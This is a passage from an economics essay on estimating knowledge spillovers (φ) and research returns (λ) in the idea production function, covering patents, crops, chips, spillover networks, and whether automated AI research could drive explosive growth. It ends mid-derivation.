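The country effects account for lasting differences between countries, such as a greater tendency to patent, and the year effects account for changes that affect all the countries at once. Porter and Stern estimated φ at 1.19 and λ at 0.48. Their estimate of φ was 0.84 when they dropped the country effects and replaced the year effects with a time trend. They concluded that a country's patenting is proportional or nearly proportional to its own stock.

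The estimate of φ depends heavily on the controls for time. It fell to 0.02 when Porter and Stern dropped them. When they replaced the controls with the patent stock of the rest of the world, the elasticity was 1.03 for the domestic stock and −1.05 for the foreign one. They argue that discoveries abroad "raise the bar", because an invention that another country has already made no longer earns a patent. With these elasticities, a 1 per cent rise in every country's stock would leave patents per researcher almost unchanged, which puts φ near 0 for these countries taken together.

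The idea production function describes the technological frontier better than it describes a single country, so that combined figure is more relevant to the dispute between Romer and Jones. However, it isn't very secure. With only post-1980 data, the foreign elasticity was 0.36 with a standard error of 0.45, and a downward trend of about 10 per cent a year accounted for the effect previously attributed to it.

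The domestic estimate has its own weakness, because the equation explains new patents using a stock that is the sum of past patents. If something other than research staff keeps a country's patenting rising for years, it raises both the stock and later patenting, and its effect is wrongly included in the spillover estimate. Porter and Stern allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next and, in a separate test, let old patents lose 20 per cent of their value a year. The domestic elasticity stayed at 0.86 or higher. They left a full statistical correction to later research.

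Porter and Stern then estimated how much the patents contributed to productivity, and found that the elasticity of TFP with respect to the domestic patent stock was only 0.05. At that value, a patent stock growing by 10 per cent a year adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Doubling the number of researchers, with λ at 0.48, would raise the contribution to about 0.7 points. They concluded that growth driven by ideas may be feasible but that its effects may be modest.

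An elasticity of 0.05 also means that σ is 0.05 in the conversion from patents to productivity, which multiplies the distance between φ and 1 by twenty. The estimate of 0.84 in patents becomes −2.2 in productivity, and the estimate of 1.19 becomes 4.8. Only a φ of exactly 1 is unchanged. Both estimates look close to Romer's assumption when knowledge is measured in patents, but when it is measured in productivity, the first implies severe fishing-out and the second implies explosive growth.

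Porter and Stern also inferred the stock of knowledge from TFP instead of counting patents. This method yields only the ratio φ/σ. They estimated it at 0.13, or 1.10 when they included the country's capital stock, and regarded the higher figure as consistent with their patent results. But if σ is 0.05, a ratio of 1.10 implies a φ of about 0.06. Errors in TFP may have lowered the ratio, though they would have to be very large to explain the difference between this φ and the patent-based estimate.

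### What steady growth cannot reveal

Porter and Stern could estimate λ and φ separately because researcher numbers and patent stocks grew at different rates in different countries. A single economy on a balanced growth path has no such variation, so its data can identify only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), no matter how many years they cover. The logarithms of A and R both rise in straight lines, so doubling both λ and 1 − φ gives the same constant growth rate, and θ can absorb the change in level.

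Actual economies are close to this case. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between the American productivity and research series that Bloom and colleagues use. With a correlation this high, 67 annual observations are only about as useful as three for separating the two parameters. When Erdil and colleagues estimated both, they got a β of 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5 and a λ of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. Their estimate of the ratio was much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive.

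Economists therefore usually bring in λ from outside. Bloom and colleagues set it at 1, partly because they see no consensus on another value and partly because they measure research effort by spending divided by wages, which already gives less weight to less talented and lower-paid researchers. Sequeira and Neves (2018), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, likewise describe the published results as too varied to give an accurate figure.

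A change in research effort that breaks the steady pattern would provide the missing information. The same three pairs of φ and λ fit an economy whose knowledge grows half as fast as its research effort, here 2 per cent a year against 4 per cent. Suppose research effort jumps tenfold overnight and then continues to grow by 4 per cent a year. The last three columns of the table give the stock of knowledge as a multiple of what it would have been without the jump.

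| φ | λ | Growth rate just after the jump | After 10 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 20% | 1.99 | 2.96 | 3.16 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.39 | 2.37 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.6% | 1.15 | 1.71 | 3.16 |

The stock of knowledge cannot jump, so the first change in the growth rate depends only on λ. The speed at which growth then fades also depends on 1 − φ. The fishing-out pair gives by far the largest burst of growth, because a field with a low φ could have kept growing at the observed rate only if extra researchers were very productive. After ten years the three growth rates are much closer together, at 5.0, 4.5 and 3.3 per cent, and the final gain is the same for all three, so telling the pairs apart requires good data from the early years.

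Sharp cuts in research would work as well as sharp increases, as long as the cause is unrelated to the state of the field, as a war or a budget crisis might be. If a government expanded research because a field had just become promising, the comparison would be unreliable because θ would have changed at the same time.

Even a clean jump in research may give a misleading λ. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and the shortage of talent to matter more when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, so a sudden expansion would give a λ that is too low for long-run purposes. Combining that λ with the ratio from the earlier steady growth would make φ too high, and past knowledge would look more helpful than it is.

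## Estimates for whole economies and for single industries

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and applied the same calculation to the American economy, computer chips, four crops, medical research and more than a thousand firms. Their study is the main evidence for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. The figures below come from the 2017 working paper. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, has the same conclusion.

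### From a research budget to a value of φ

Bloom and colleagues first measure research effort by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. For the whole economy, they use the average annual earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of such people the budget could have hired, or "effective researchers". A laboratory that spends $10 million when graduates earn $50,000 has 200 effective researchers. If it spends $40 million a generation later, when graduates earn $100,000, it has 400.

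Research productivity is the technology's growth rate divided by this number. If the laboratory's technology improved by 2 per cent a year in both periods, its research productivity has halved, because the same growth now takes twice the effort.

To get from there to β, one needs to know how far the technology advanced in the meantime. With λ at 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so

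β = (rate at which research productivity falls)/(growth rate of A)

If the laboratory's technology doubled while its research productivity halved, β is 1 and φ is 0. If the technology instead improved thirtyfold, the same halving gives a β of only 0.2.

When λ is not 1, R^λ replaces R. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with λ = 0.75. Effort then grows more slowly, so the measured fall in research productivity is smaller.

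### The American economy

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by TFP growth and research spending by American investment in "intellectual property products", which consists mainly of R&D but also includes software, music, books and films. Since the 1930s, effective research has risen 23-fold, or by 4.3 per cent a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. If TFP growth had stayed constant, research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of 23 because of the rise in effective research. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

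Research productivity in the United States has halved about every 13 years, so research effort has had to double that often to keep growth constant. Together with TFP growth of about 1.5 per cent a year, this implies a β of 3.4 and a φ of −2.4, which Jones later rounded to 3 and −2.

If λ is 0.75, φ rises to about −1.6. The ratio λ/β stays at about 0.29, close to the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues estimated from the same series. For φ to reach zero, λ would have to be below about 0.2, so doubling research effort would increase the flow of new ideas by no more than 15 per cent. If productivity is the measure of knowledge, then, the American record is consistent with standing on shoulders only if duplication is extreme.

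Bloom and colleagues counted only American research, although American firms also use foreign ideas. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, had built a model in which all countries near the frontier add to one world stock of knowledge, so R is the number of researchers in all of them, adjusted for education. Jones called American growth between 1950 and 1993 a constant growth path rather than a balanced one because it was steady but most of its causes could not continue forever.

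An economist who mistook those years for a balanced path would misestimate φ. They would attribute all of the growth to population growth, which contributed less than a fifth of it. For a given λ, they would then infer a β at most a fifth of its true value. A β of 3.4 would look like 0.7, and φ would appear to be 0.3 instead of −2.4.

### Crops and computer chips

The table gives results for every case in which Bloom and colleagues measured progress as a percentage growth rate. The last column rescales each β by the smaller change in research productivity they found with λ at 0.75. The two versions for each crop differ in which research they count.

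| Case | Period | Research productivity, change per year (λ = 1) | β (λ = 1) | φ (λ = 1) | φ (λ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Corn, version 1 | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | −6.2 | −4.7 |
| Corn, version 2 | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | −3.5 | −2.8 |
| Soybeans, version 1 | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | −5.3 | −3.7 |
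| Soybeans, version 2 | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Cotton, version 1 | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Cotton, version 2 | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Wheat, version 1 | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | −5.8 | −4.6 |
| Wheat, version 2 | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| Firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Firms, by market value | three decades | −9.2% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
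| Firms, by employment | three decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Firms, by sales per worker | three decades | −4.5% | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Most of the crop estimates are strongly negative. For corn, φ is between −6.2 and −3.5, which means that past improvements have made even the next bushel per acre much harder to achieve. But the estimates depend heavily on which research is counted. For corn, switching between the two versions of the research count changes φ by 2.7, more than reducing λ to 0.75 does. For cotton, the switch moves φ from −1.5 to 1.9, from fishing-out to accelerating growth. In the second version, cotton research grew by only about 1 per cent a year while yield growth sped up. Forty years of data on one crop are evidently not enough to determine φ when it is uncertain which research to count.

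Chips have a much smaller β than the economy, even though their research productivity fell faster, because β measures the loss per unit of progress and chips progressed far more. Research productivity for chips fell 7 per cent a year while density grew 35 per cent a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore raises the research needed for the next one by about 15 per cent. Over about 21 doublings, that compounds to the eighteenfold increase in research effort between the early 1970s and 2014. In the American economy, by contrast, a doubling of TFP raises the research needed for the next doubling more than tenfold.

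Research productivity in chips therefore fell quickly because chip density rose so much, even though β was fairly small. If β had been zero, the eighteenfold increase in research effort would have raised the growth rate of chip density eighteenfold. Intel, Samsung, TSMC and other firms kept expanding their research anyway. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the extra cost was worthwhile because many industries use chips, so demand for better ones grew quickly. They mention the speed of aeroplanes as a possible opposite case, in which a large β would keep progress slow.

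### Medicine and firms

For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured research output as years of life saved, and research effort as the number of scientific publications or, more narrowly, of clinical trials. Between 1975 and 2006, cancer publications rose 3.5-fold and publications on clinical trials 14-fold. The years of life saved per thousand people peaked at over 100 around 1990, then fell to about 60 in the 2000s. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but with just over one by 2006.

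Bloom and colleagues define research productivity differently here, dividing annual output, rather than its growth rate, by effort. If knowledge is the running total of years of life saved and λ is 1, a fall in this ratio is evidence that φ is below 0. Five of the six medical series still decline when λ is 0.75. The exception is cancer research measured by all publications, where a fall of 0.6 per cent a year becomes a rise of 0.4 per cent. Publications are a doubtful measure of effort, since scientists may have started to publish more papers for the same amount of work. In both cancer series, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so the full-period figures combine two opposite trends.

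The case studies have a possible flaw. If each firm is a separate product line and the number of chip makers grew as fast as chip research, research effort per line stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues therefore used Compustat, a database of publicly traded companies, to compare individual firms' research spending with growth in their sales, market value, employment and sales per worker. The sales data covered 469 firms over three decades. Effective research at these firms rose almost fourfold on average, and research productivity fell by a factor of nine.

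These results are stronger evidence against constant research productivity than for any particular value of φ. Research productivity changed by less than 1 per cent a year at fewer than 5 per cent of the firms. But a firm's sales can slow because its market is full or a competitor has arrived, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those firms with a minimum growth rate of 1 per cent, research productivity still fell by about 10 per cent a year.

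Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* sets this evidence beside other studies. There are exceptions to the decline. Research productivity rose at about 12 per cent of the firms with three decades of sales data, in the second version for cotton, and in early cancer research. Bloom and colleagues also point out a loophole in their argument. If all the additional research went into improving existing products, the amount of research that creates new kinds of product could have stayed constant, and that research could have remained equally productive. They think this is unlikely, because no growth model explains why a growing population would keep that part of research at a constant size.

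### Surveys of published estimates

Neves and Sequeira surveyed other economists' regression estimates of φ, and Sequeira and Neves surveyed estimates of λ. Meta-analyses like these usually average the published estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. They can also correct for publication bias, which might inflate the average φ if journals prefer papers that find a clear spillover.

An average φ has no clear meaning, though, if some studies measure knowledge by patents and others by productivity. Porter and Stern estimate 0.84 using patents, and Bloom and colleagues estimate −2.4 using productivity, which gives an average of about −0.8. But Porter and Stern's own conversion from patents to productivity changes their estimate to −2.2, which is close to Bloom and colleagues' result and far from the average.

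Averaging φ and λ separately creates a second problem, because a study that finds a low λ will tend to find a high φ in the same data. For example, φ = 0.5 with λ = 0.25 and φ = −1 with λ = 1 both give a ratio λ/(1 − φ) of 0.5, but combining φ from the first pair with λ from the second gives a ratio of 2. Averages from two different sets of studies can produce the same error, so they are safer for showing the range of φ and λ than for calculating r.

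### What counts as research

Some R&D does not aim at anything new. A firm may copy a competitor's product or, as Bloom and colleagues suggest, do "defensive" research to protect its market position. Some crop research only keeps pests from reducing existing yields. If such work is a constant share of R&D, it does not affect β, which depends on how fast effort grows. If the share has risen, research aimed at something new has grown more slowly than measured R&D, so φ is higher than the estimate, while λ is unchanged.

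The correction is probably moderate. If imitation and defensive work had risen from nothing to half of all American research since the 1930s, φ would be about −1.8 instead of −2.4. Research productivity would have stayed constant only if genuine research had fallen from all of the spending to about a fortieth of it.

The economists Ekerdt and Wu raise a different objection, mainly concerning λ: less able people enter research as it expands. If average ability falls by 10 per cent each time the number of researchers doubles, each doubling raises effective effort by only 80 per cent, which makes λ about 0.85 even without duplication. An economist who assumes that λ is 1 will attribute this loss to fishing-out instead. With this correction, the American φ would be about −2.

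Dividing spending by a wage already corrects for part of this, but only as far as pay reflects research ability. The wage used, average graduate earnings, may also rise more slowly than the cost of hiring a researcher of a given ability, because the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. If the difference were 1 percentage point a year, correcting for it would make the American φ about −1.7. This second correction lowers the measured growth of research effort, so it changes φ but not λ.

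Research equipment could change the estimate in the opposite direction. Growiec, McAdam and Muck (2023) ask how estimates of the idea production function change when it includes R&D capital, noting that early statisticians ran regressions without computers. Bloom and colleagues count a $100,000 computer as one researcher if graduates earn $100,000, however powerful the computer is. Because computing has become much cheaper relative to wages, this measure probably understates the growth of research effort. Including better equipment in R would therefore make the fall in research productivity steeper and φ lower. But much of that equipment exists because of earlier discoveries. An economist who counts only people in R includes the equipment's contribution in φ, as part of standing on shoulders, so the two values of φ measure different things.

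Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that research effort in agriculture has risen considerably relative to productivity growth. They reject the inference that ideas are harder to find, because it assumes that growth is proportional to the number of researchers and that an idea is a constant percentage improvement. Their criticism concerns how to interpret the evidence and leaves φ and λ unchanged. It is a good objection to the slogan that ideas are getting harder to find, and Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about units. It applies less to the estimates for corn, soybeans and wheat, where φ is so far below 0 that even constant additions to yield, in bushels, have required more and more research.

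### Inventions that add less to growth

All the estimates based on productivity assume that inventions show up as productivity growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. That would reduce how much each idea adds to measured productivity without changing φ or λ, but an economist who uses TFP to measure A would mistake this for a lower φ. If selling problems explain the whole slowdown in American TFP growth since the 1930s, they account for a factor of less than two in the 41-fold fall in research productivity. Correcting for them would then raise φ from −2.4 to about −1.9. Selling would need to have become about 40 times less effective to explain the whole fall.

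Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. Over four decades, American firms' average patents per unit of R&D input increased. The percentage by which patents rise when R&D inputs rise by 1 per cent stayed flat or went up, so the study gives no sign that λ has fallen within firms. It can't rule out more duplication between firms, because two companies that pursue similar inventions may both obtain patents. The relationship between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth was positive and fairly steady. But after controlling for patents, Fort and colleagues found that firms' average growth had declined.

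Their first result need not contradict Bloom and colleagues, because the two studies define research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues divide new patents by research inputs, whereas Bloom and colleagues divide a growth rate by research effort. If the stock of patents and research effort both double, and the number of new patents a year rises 2.2-fold, patents per unit of research rise by 10 per cent, but research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense falls by 45 per cent. With λ at 1, φ in this example is about 0.14. Rising patents per unit of R&D therefore suggest standing on shoulders when knowledge is measured in patents, but they don't support Romer's value of 1.

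If firms now patented smaller inventions, the relationship between patents and productivity growth should have weakened, but it has stayed steady. The decline in the remaining growth is harder to interpret. It could come from weaker competition or other economic changes unrelated to φ. But firms also grow by using other firms' discoveries, and accounting for a firm's own patents does not remove that benefit. If discoveries elsewhere have become less useful to the average firm, part of the decline that Fort and colleagues attribute to growth comes from a change in spillovers.

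## Exhaustion within a field and spillovers between fields

Discoveries in one field also help researchers in others, so a field can run out of easy ideas while knowledge as a whole still makes research easier. For example, drug chemists may be running out of promising compounds to test, while faster computers developed for other purposes make each test cheaper. A single φ combines the two effects, so its value depends on how fast the other fields are advancing.

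### A function for several fields

To separate the effects, give each field i its own stock of knowledge A_i and its own research effort R_i, and let every stock affect every field:

dA_i/dt = θ_i·R_i^λ·A₁^(φ_i1)·A₂^(φ_i2)·…·A_n^(φ_in)

The exponent φ_ij is the percentage change in field i's new knowledge per year when field j's stock rises by 1 per cent. It is the field's own effect when i and j are the same field, and a cross effect otherwise. The exponents form the spillover matrix, a square table with a row for each receiving field and a column for each supplying field.

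Take two fields, each with an own effect of −0.3 and a cross effect of 0.9. For field 1,

dA₁/dt = θ₁·R₁^λ·A₁^(−0.3)·A₂^0.9

and field 2 has the same function with the two stocks swapped. With research effort fixed, doubling the stocks has these effects on field 1:

| Which stock doubles | New knowledge per year in field 1 | Growth rate of field 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Field 1 only | × 0.81 | × 0.41 |
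| Field 2 only | × 1.87 | × 1.87 |
| Both | × 1.52 | × 0.76 |

An economist who holds field 2's stock of knowledge fixed will find a φ of −0.3, meaning that past knowledge in field 1 hinders new research there (fishing-out). If both stocks grow at the same rate, the economist will instead find the sum of the two exponents, 0.6, meaning that past knowledge helps (standing on shoulders). Suppose both stocks start out growing at 2 per cent a year and the number of researchers stays constant. Each stock then grows 4.3-fold in a century, but field 1's stock grows only 2.7-fold if field 2's does not grow at all.

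Most historical studies of single industries estimate neither number. The method that Bloom and colleagues use compares the fall in a field's research productivity with the field's own progress, so it credits any outside help to the field's own stock. If growth is steady enough for the two growth rates to keep the same ratio, the resulting estimate is

φ₁₁ + φ₁₂·(g₂/g₁)

where g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates of the two stocks. In the example, it is 0.15 if field 2 grows half as fast as field 1 and zero if it grows a third as fast. The strongly negative estimates for crops therefore already include whatever plant breeders gained from chemistry and genetics. If that help was positive, fishing-out within crop research is even more severe than those figures suggest.

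### What takes the place of φ

Adding the exponents works in this example because both fields have the same total. When the totals differ, the largest eigenvalue of the spillover matrix replaces φ.

Suppose each field's stock of knowledge changes by a small percentage, which may differ between fields. If the percentage change in each field's new knowledge per year is the same multiple of the change in its own stock, that multiple is an eigenvalue of the matrix. In the example, raising both stocks by 1 per cent raises new knowledge in both fields by 0.6 per cent, so 0.6 is an eigenvalue. The other is −1.2, for a mix in which one stock rises while the other falls. As long as no cross effect is negative, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a mix in which no stock falls, so it describes fields that advance together.

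The threshold at 1 works as before, and the formula for balanced growth also carries over. On a balanced growth path each field satisfies

g_i = λ·g_R + φ_i1·g₁ + φ_i2·g₂ + … + φ_in·g_n

if research effort grows at the same rate g_R everywhere. In the example this becomes g = λ·g_R + 0.6·g, so g = λ·g_R/(1 − 0.6). With λ at 1 and research effort growing by 4 per cent a year, both fields grow by 10 per cent a year. A forecast based on the own effect alone would be 3.1 per cent.

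Cross effects raise the largest eigenvalue only if knowledge flows both ways. For two fields with equal own effects, this eigenvalue is the own effect plus the square root of the product of the cross effects. If field 1 still gains 0.9 from field 2 but field 2 gains only 0.1 from field 1, the eigenvalue falls from 0.6 to 0. If field 2 gains nothing from field 1, the eigenvalue is −0.3, the same as with no spillovers between the fields. Field 1 still grows faster than it would alone, but its growth now depends on field 2.

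The economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes the start of modern growth to such a two-way flow between scientific understanding and practical technique. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) expresses his theory as two cross-elasticities, one for each direction, to be estimated from historical titles in twenty-year periods. The estimates are reliable only if no common shock, such as a burst of interest in a subject, made a title both more innovative and more closely connected to the other kind of knowledge.

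*Technology networks* (2017) applies the same mathematics to patent classes, with a simpler model in which innovation in a field is proportional to activity in the fields linked to it. Growth is therefore exponential whenever the largest eigenvalue is above 0, which requires at least one closed loop. In the *Technology networks* data, classes in or fed by such loops started with about twice as many patent applications on average as the rest, and by 2011 they had ten times as many. This fits the theory but is weak evidence that the loops caused faster patenting. A class with many patents has more opportunities to form links, so rapid patenting may have put it in a loop.

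### Explosive growth in an innovation network

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general semi-endogenous growth model with a network of research sectors. Ideas have diminishing returns, but research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. Automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research sectors raise one another's productivity. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

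For two fields and the technological loop alone, that condition can be written as

φ₁₂·φ₂₁ > β₁·β₂

where each β is 1 minus the field's own effect and both are positive. This is the same as a largest eigenvalue above 1. In the example, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. A lasting 1 per cent gain in field 2 eventually adds 0.69 per cent to field 1's stock, which then adds 0.48 per cent to field 2's. Each round is smaller than the last, so the gain dies out.

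Now suppose field 1 is AI software, and AI does all of its research on a fixed amount of hardware. A 1 per cent gain in software efficiency then adds 1 per cent to research effort, which raises the software field's own effect by λ. If λ is 0.8, the own effect rises from −0.3 to 0.5. Software on its own would still slow down, because 0.5 is below 1. But β₁ has fallen to 0.5, so the right side of the condition is 0.65, less than 0.81. A 1 per cent gain in field 2 now adds 1.8 per cent to software, which in turn adds 1.25 per cent to field 2. The largest eigenvalue is 1.08, and both fields accelerate. These exponents are invented, but they show how automating one field can make a network explosive even if that field could not sustain an acceleration on its own.

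The economic loop adds to this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues build on the network model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. If a 1 per cent improvement in software raised output by 0.2 per cent, and the economy spent a constant share of output on research, research effort would also rise by 0.2 per cent. With λ at 0.8, new knowledge would rise by 0.16 per cent.

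Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. They assumed full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of research in other sectors. Within six years, the simulated economy reached a singularity, the point at which the model's growth becomes infinite. They also found that bottlenecks, such as research tasks that AI cannot yet do, don't overturn the result if automation of tasks advances fast enough.

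The six years are counted from full automation of software research, not from today. For current systems, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI performance, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, though they see signs that it is rising.

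The singularity also depends on the equation being a power function. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if dA/dt were instead proportional to A·log A, growth would be faster than exponential but A would never become infinite. He also shows that a singularity is impossible unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks towards zero. Neither point rules out a large acceleration. Its size would depend partly on the cross effects, which are hard to measure.

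### Evidence from patent citations

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so researchers can use citations to trace knowledge between fields. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used 1.8 million American patents applied for between 1975 and 2004. From citations made before 1995, they measured how often patents in each field cited patents in every other field, and how many years later. They then predicted each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004 by combining those citation rates with the number of patents in the cited, or "upstream", fields over the previous ten years.

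"Chemicals: Coating" and "Nuclear & X-rays", which had similar patenting rates in 1975–1984, illustrate the method. The nuclear field drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings drew a similar share from miscellaneous chemicals. Over the next decade, patenting grew much less in electrical measuring than in miscellaneous chemicals. After 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray technology.

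Across 36 broad fields, differences in upstream patenting explained 55 per cent of the variation in patenting levels. Much of that could reflect lasting differences in size, so Acemoglu and colleagues also compared each field with its own average and removed changes common to all fields. Upstream patenting then explained 14 per cent of the remaining variation. A 10 per cent rise in predicted patenting was associated with an 8.5 per cent rise in actual patenting, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Among 353 narrower classes, the corresponding rise was only 3 to 4 per cent. These figures exclude citations within a field, where a lasting influence such as government funding can be mistaken for a spillover.

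Most citations nevertheless come from within the same field. One year after an invention, 62 per cent of the citations it receives come from the same narrow class, and after ten years 51 per cent do. Outside influence is concentrated in a few sources. The ten most important upstream classes had a clear effect, the next ten had a small and imprecisely estimated one, and classes beyond those had no positive effect. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that knowledge is neither one common pool nor a set of separate stocks. A spillover matrix for real technologies would therefore have large entries on the diagonal and only a few large ones elsewhere in each row.

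A common cause could still explain part of the pattern. If demand for mobile phones rises, patenting may increase in both batteries and radio equipment without either field helping the other. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, addressed this by using tax rules that changed the cost of R&D more in some sectors than in others. A tax cut that mainly benefits an upstream field increases its patenting for reasons unrelated to research opportunities downstream. Their data cover more than 36 million patents in 131 technology classes, from over 40 patent authorities between 1976 and 2020. Patenting in a field responded to earlier patenting in upstream fields but not in downstream ones. A shock common to linked fields would have produced both responses, so this is good evidence that spillovers between fields exist.

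Neither study provides values of φ_ij that could be used directly in the matrix. Acemoglu and colleagues leave research effort out of their equation for simplicity. If progress upstream makes a field more attractive and draws in researchers, the estimate combines the spillover with the effect of the extra researchers. Citations can't be used to measure fishing-out, because they record which earlier work an inventor used but not how much harder the invention was to make. The knowledge is also counted in patents, which creates problems with units.

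Liu and Ma go further and choose exponents for their growth model, but they require each field's exponents to add up to 1. This makes the largest eigenvalue exactly 1, so growth continues without exploding. The requirement extends Romer's assumption to a network, and because they impose it, their results cannot be evidence for it.

In their citation data, 70 per cent of the citations in American patents are to other American patents, but the domestic share is well below half in China, South Korea and Germany. An estimate of φ for these three countries that uses only the domestic stock therefore omits most of the knowledge that their inventors cite.

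### Growth from new fields

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of fields, but a growing economy also opens new ones. This creates the reverse aggregation problem, because research productivity can fall in every existing field without falling overall.

Suppose that research productivity in each field halves every decade after the field opens, and that in every decade half of all researchers work in fields that have just opened and half in fields that are ten years old. Average research productivity then stays at three quarters of a new field's level, even though every field is running out of easy ideas. Studies of particular industries are especially likely to miss how new fields keep up the average, because only old fields have decades of data.

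Bloom and colleagues answer the objection by considering an extreme case in which nobody can improve existing products and all growth comes from inventing new ones. The right test would then be research productivity in the whole economy, because the economy's growth includes the contribution of every new field. That productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, and they write in their abstract that the decline appears "at various levels of (dis)aggregation". New fields have evidently not opened fast enough, or been productive enough, to make up for the decline in old ones.

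This convincingly rebuts the claim that overall research productivity is constant. Official statistics may miss part of the value of new products, but they would have to understate today's productivity growth 41-fold for research productivity to have stayed constant. The rebuttal does not show that new fields matter little, however, because the aggregate decline might have been much worse without them.

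The objection does hold against applying an estimate from one field to the whole economy. A φ estimated for corn describes what happens when people keep working on corn yields, so it would overstate how fast growth becomes harder in an economy that can move its researchers to other fields.

### What counts as the field for AI software

Studies of AI software usually count only the people or computing power devoted to improving algorithmic efficiency. But AI researchers also use chips that other companies designed, mathematics that is often much older than the field, and a large body of academic papers and free software. Leaving these out can make the estimate of φ too high or too low.

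If outside knowledge grew steadily during the study period, the estimated φ overstates how much past progress in AI software helps further progress. Suppose the own effect is 0, the cross effect from chips and mathematics is 0.9, and the outside stock has grown a third as fast as algorithmic efficiency. An economist who ignores the outside stock will estimate φ at 0.3. That estimate works for forecasting as long as the ratio of the two growth rates stays the same. If automation makes software advance ten times as fast while the other fields continue at their old pace, the outside fields contribute a tenth as much to the effective φ, which falls to 0.03. An estimate from years when all these fields grew is therefore too optimistic for an acceleration confined to software.

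Chips also matter because AI companies often use a large part of their computing for experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues note. If that computing has grown faster than the research staff, counting only the staff makes the estimate of φ too high, as leaving out other research equipment does.

Omitting academics makes the estimate of φ too low if their numbers have grown more slowly than company staff, and too high if they have grown faster. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady 60 per cent a year and λ is 1. If research staff at AI companies grow by 40 per cent a year, β appears to be 0.67 and φ 0.33. But if the total number of contributors, including academics and volunteers, grows by only 20 per cent a year, β is 0.33 and φ is 0.67. Counting people who publish papers is one way to include outside researchers.

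Knowledge also flows back from AI software to the fields it draws on. Better AI can help engineers design chips and mathematicians prove theorems, and the results may later improve AI software. An estimate for software alone leaves out this return flow, so it understates the largest eigenvalue of the wider network. How much this matters depends on the speed of the return flow as well as its strength. A better training method can spread in weeks, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured and installed before AI researchers can use it.

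The right boundary therefore depends on the question. If AI automates only software research and other fields continue as before, the software field's own effect is what matters. If AI also speeds up chip design and mathematics, the forecast must also include the effects that software and these fields have on each other. Using the historical φ in either case assumes that the other fields will keep their old pace relative to software.

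A single company is an even narrower field than AI software. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the eigenvalue rule to AI developers that learn from each other through published research, shared software and hiring each other's staff. Suppose each of two companies has a total own effect of 0.7, including its AI's contribution to its own research, and a cross effect of 0.4. The largest eigenvalue for the pair is 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. If the companies became more secretive and the cross effect fell to 0.2, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.9 and growth would slow, even though each company's own effect was unchanged.

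## Whether the spillover parameter is constant

An estimate of φ from past data is useful for forecasting only if φ stays the same as knowledge grows. Growth economists usually assume that it does. In their idea production function, the stock of knowledge, A, is raised to a constant power φ. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones introduces this form "to simplify further".

### Why economists use a power function

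Simplicity isn't the only reason, because balanced growth is impossible without a constant φ. To see why, replace A^φ with any function f(A):

dA/dt = θ·f(A)·R^λ

The local value of φ, written φ(A), is the percentage change in f(A) when A rises by 1 per cent from its current level. Dividing by A, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

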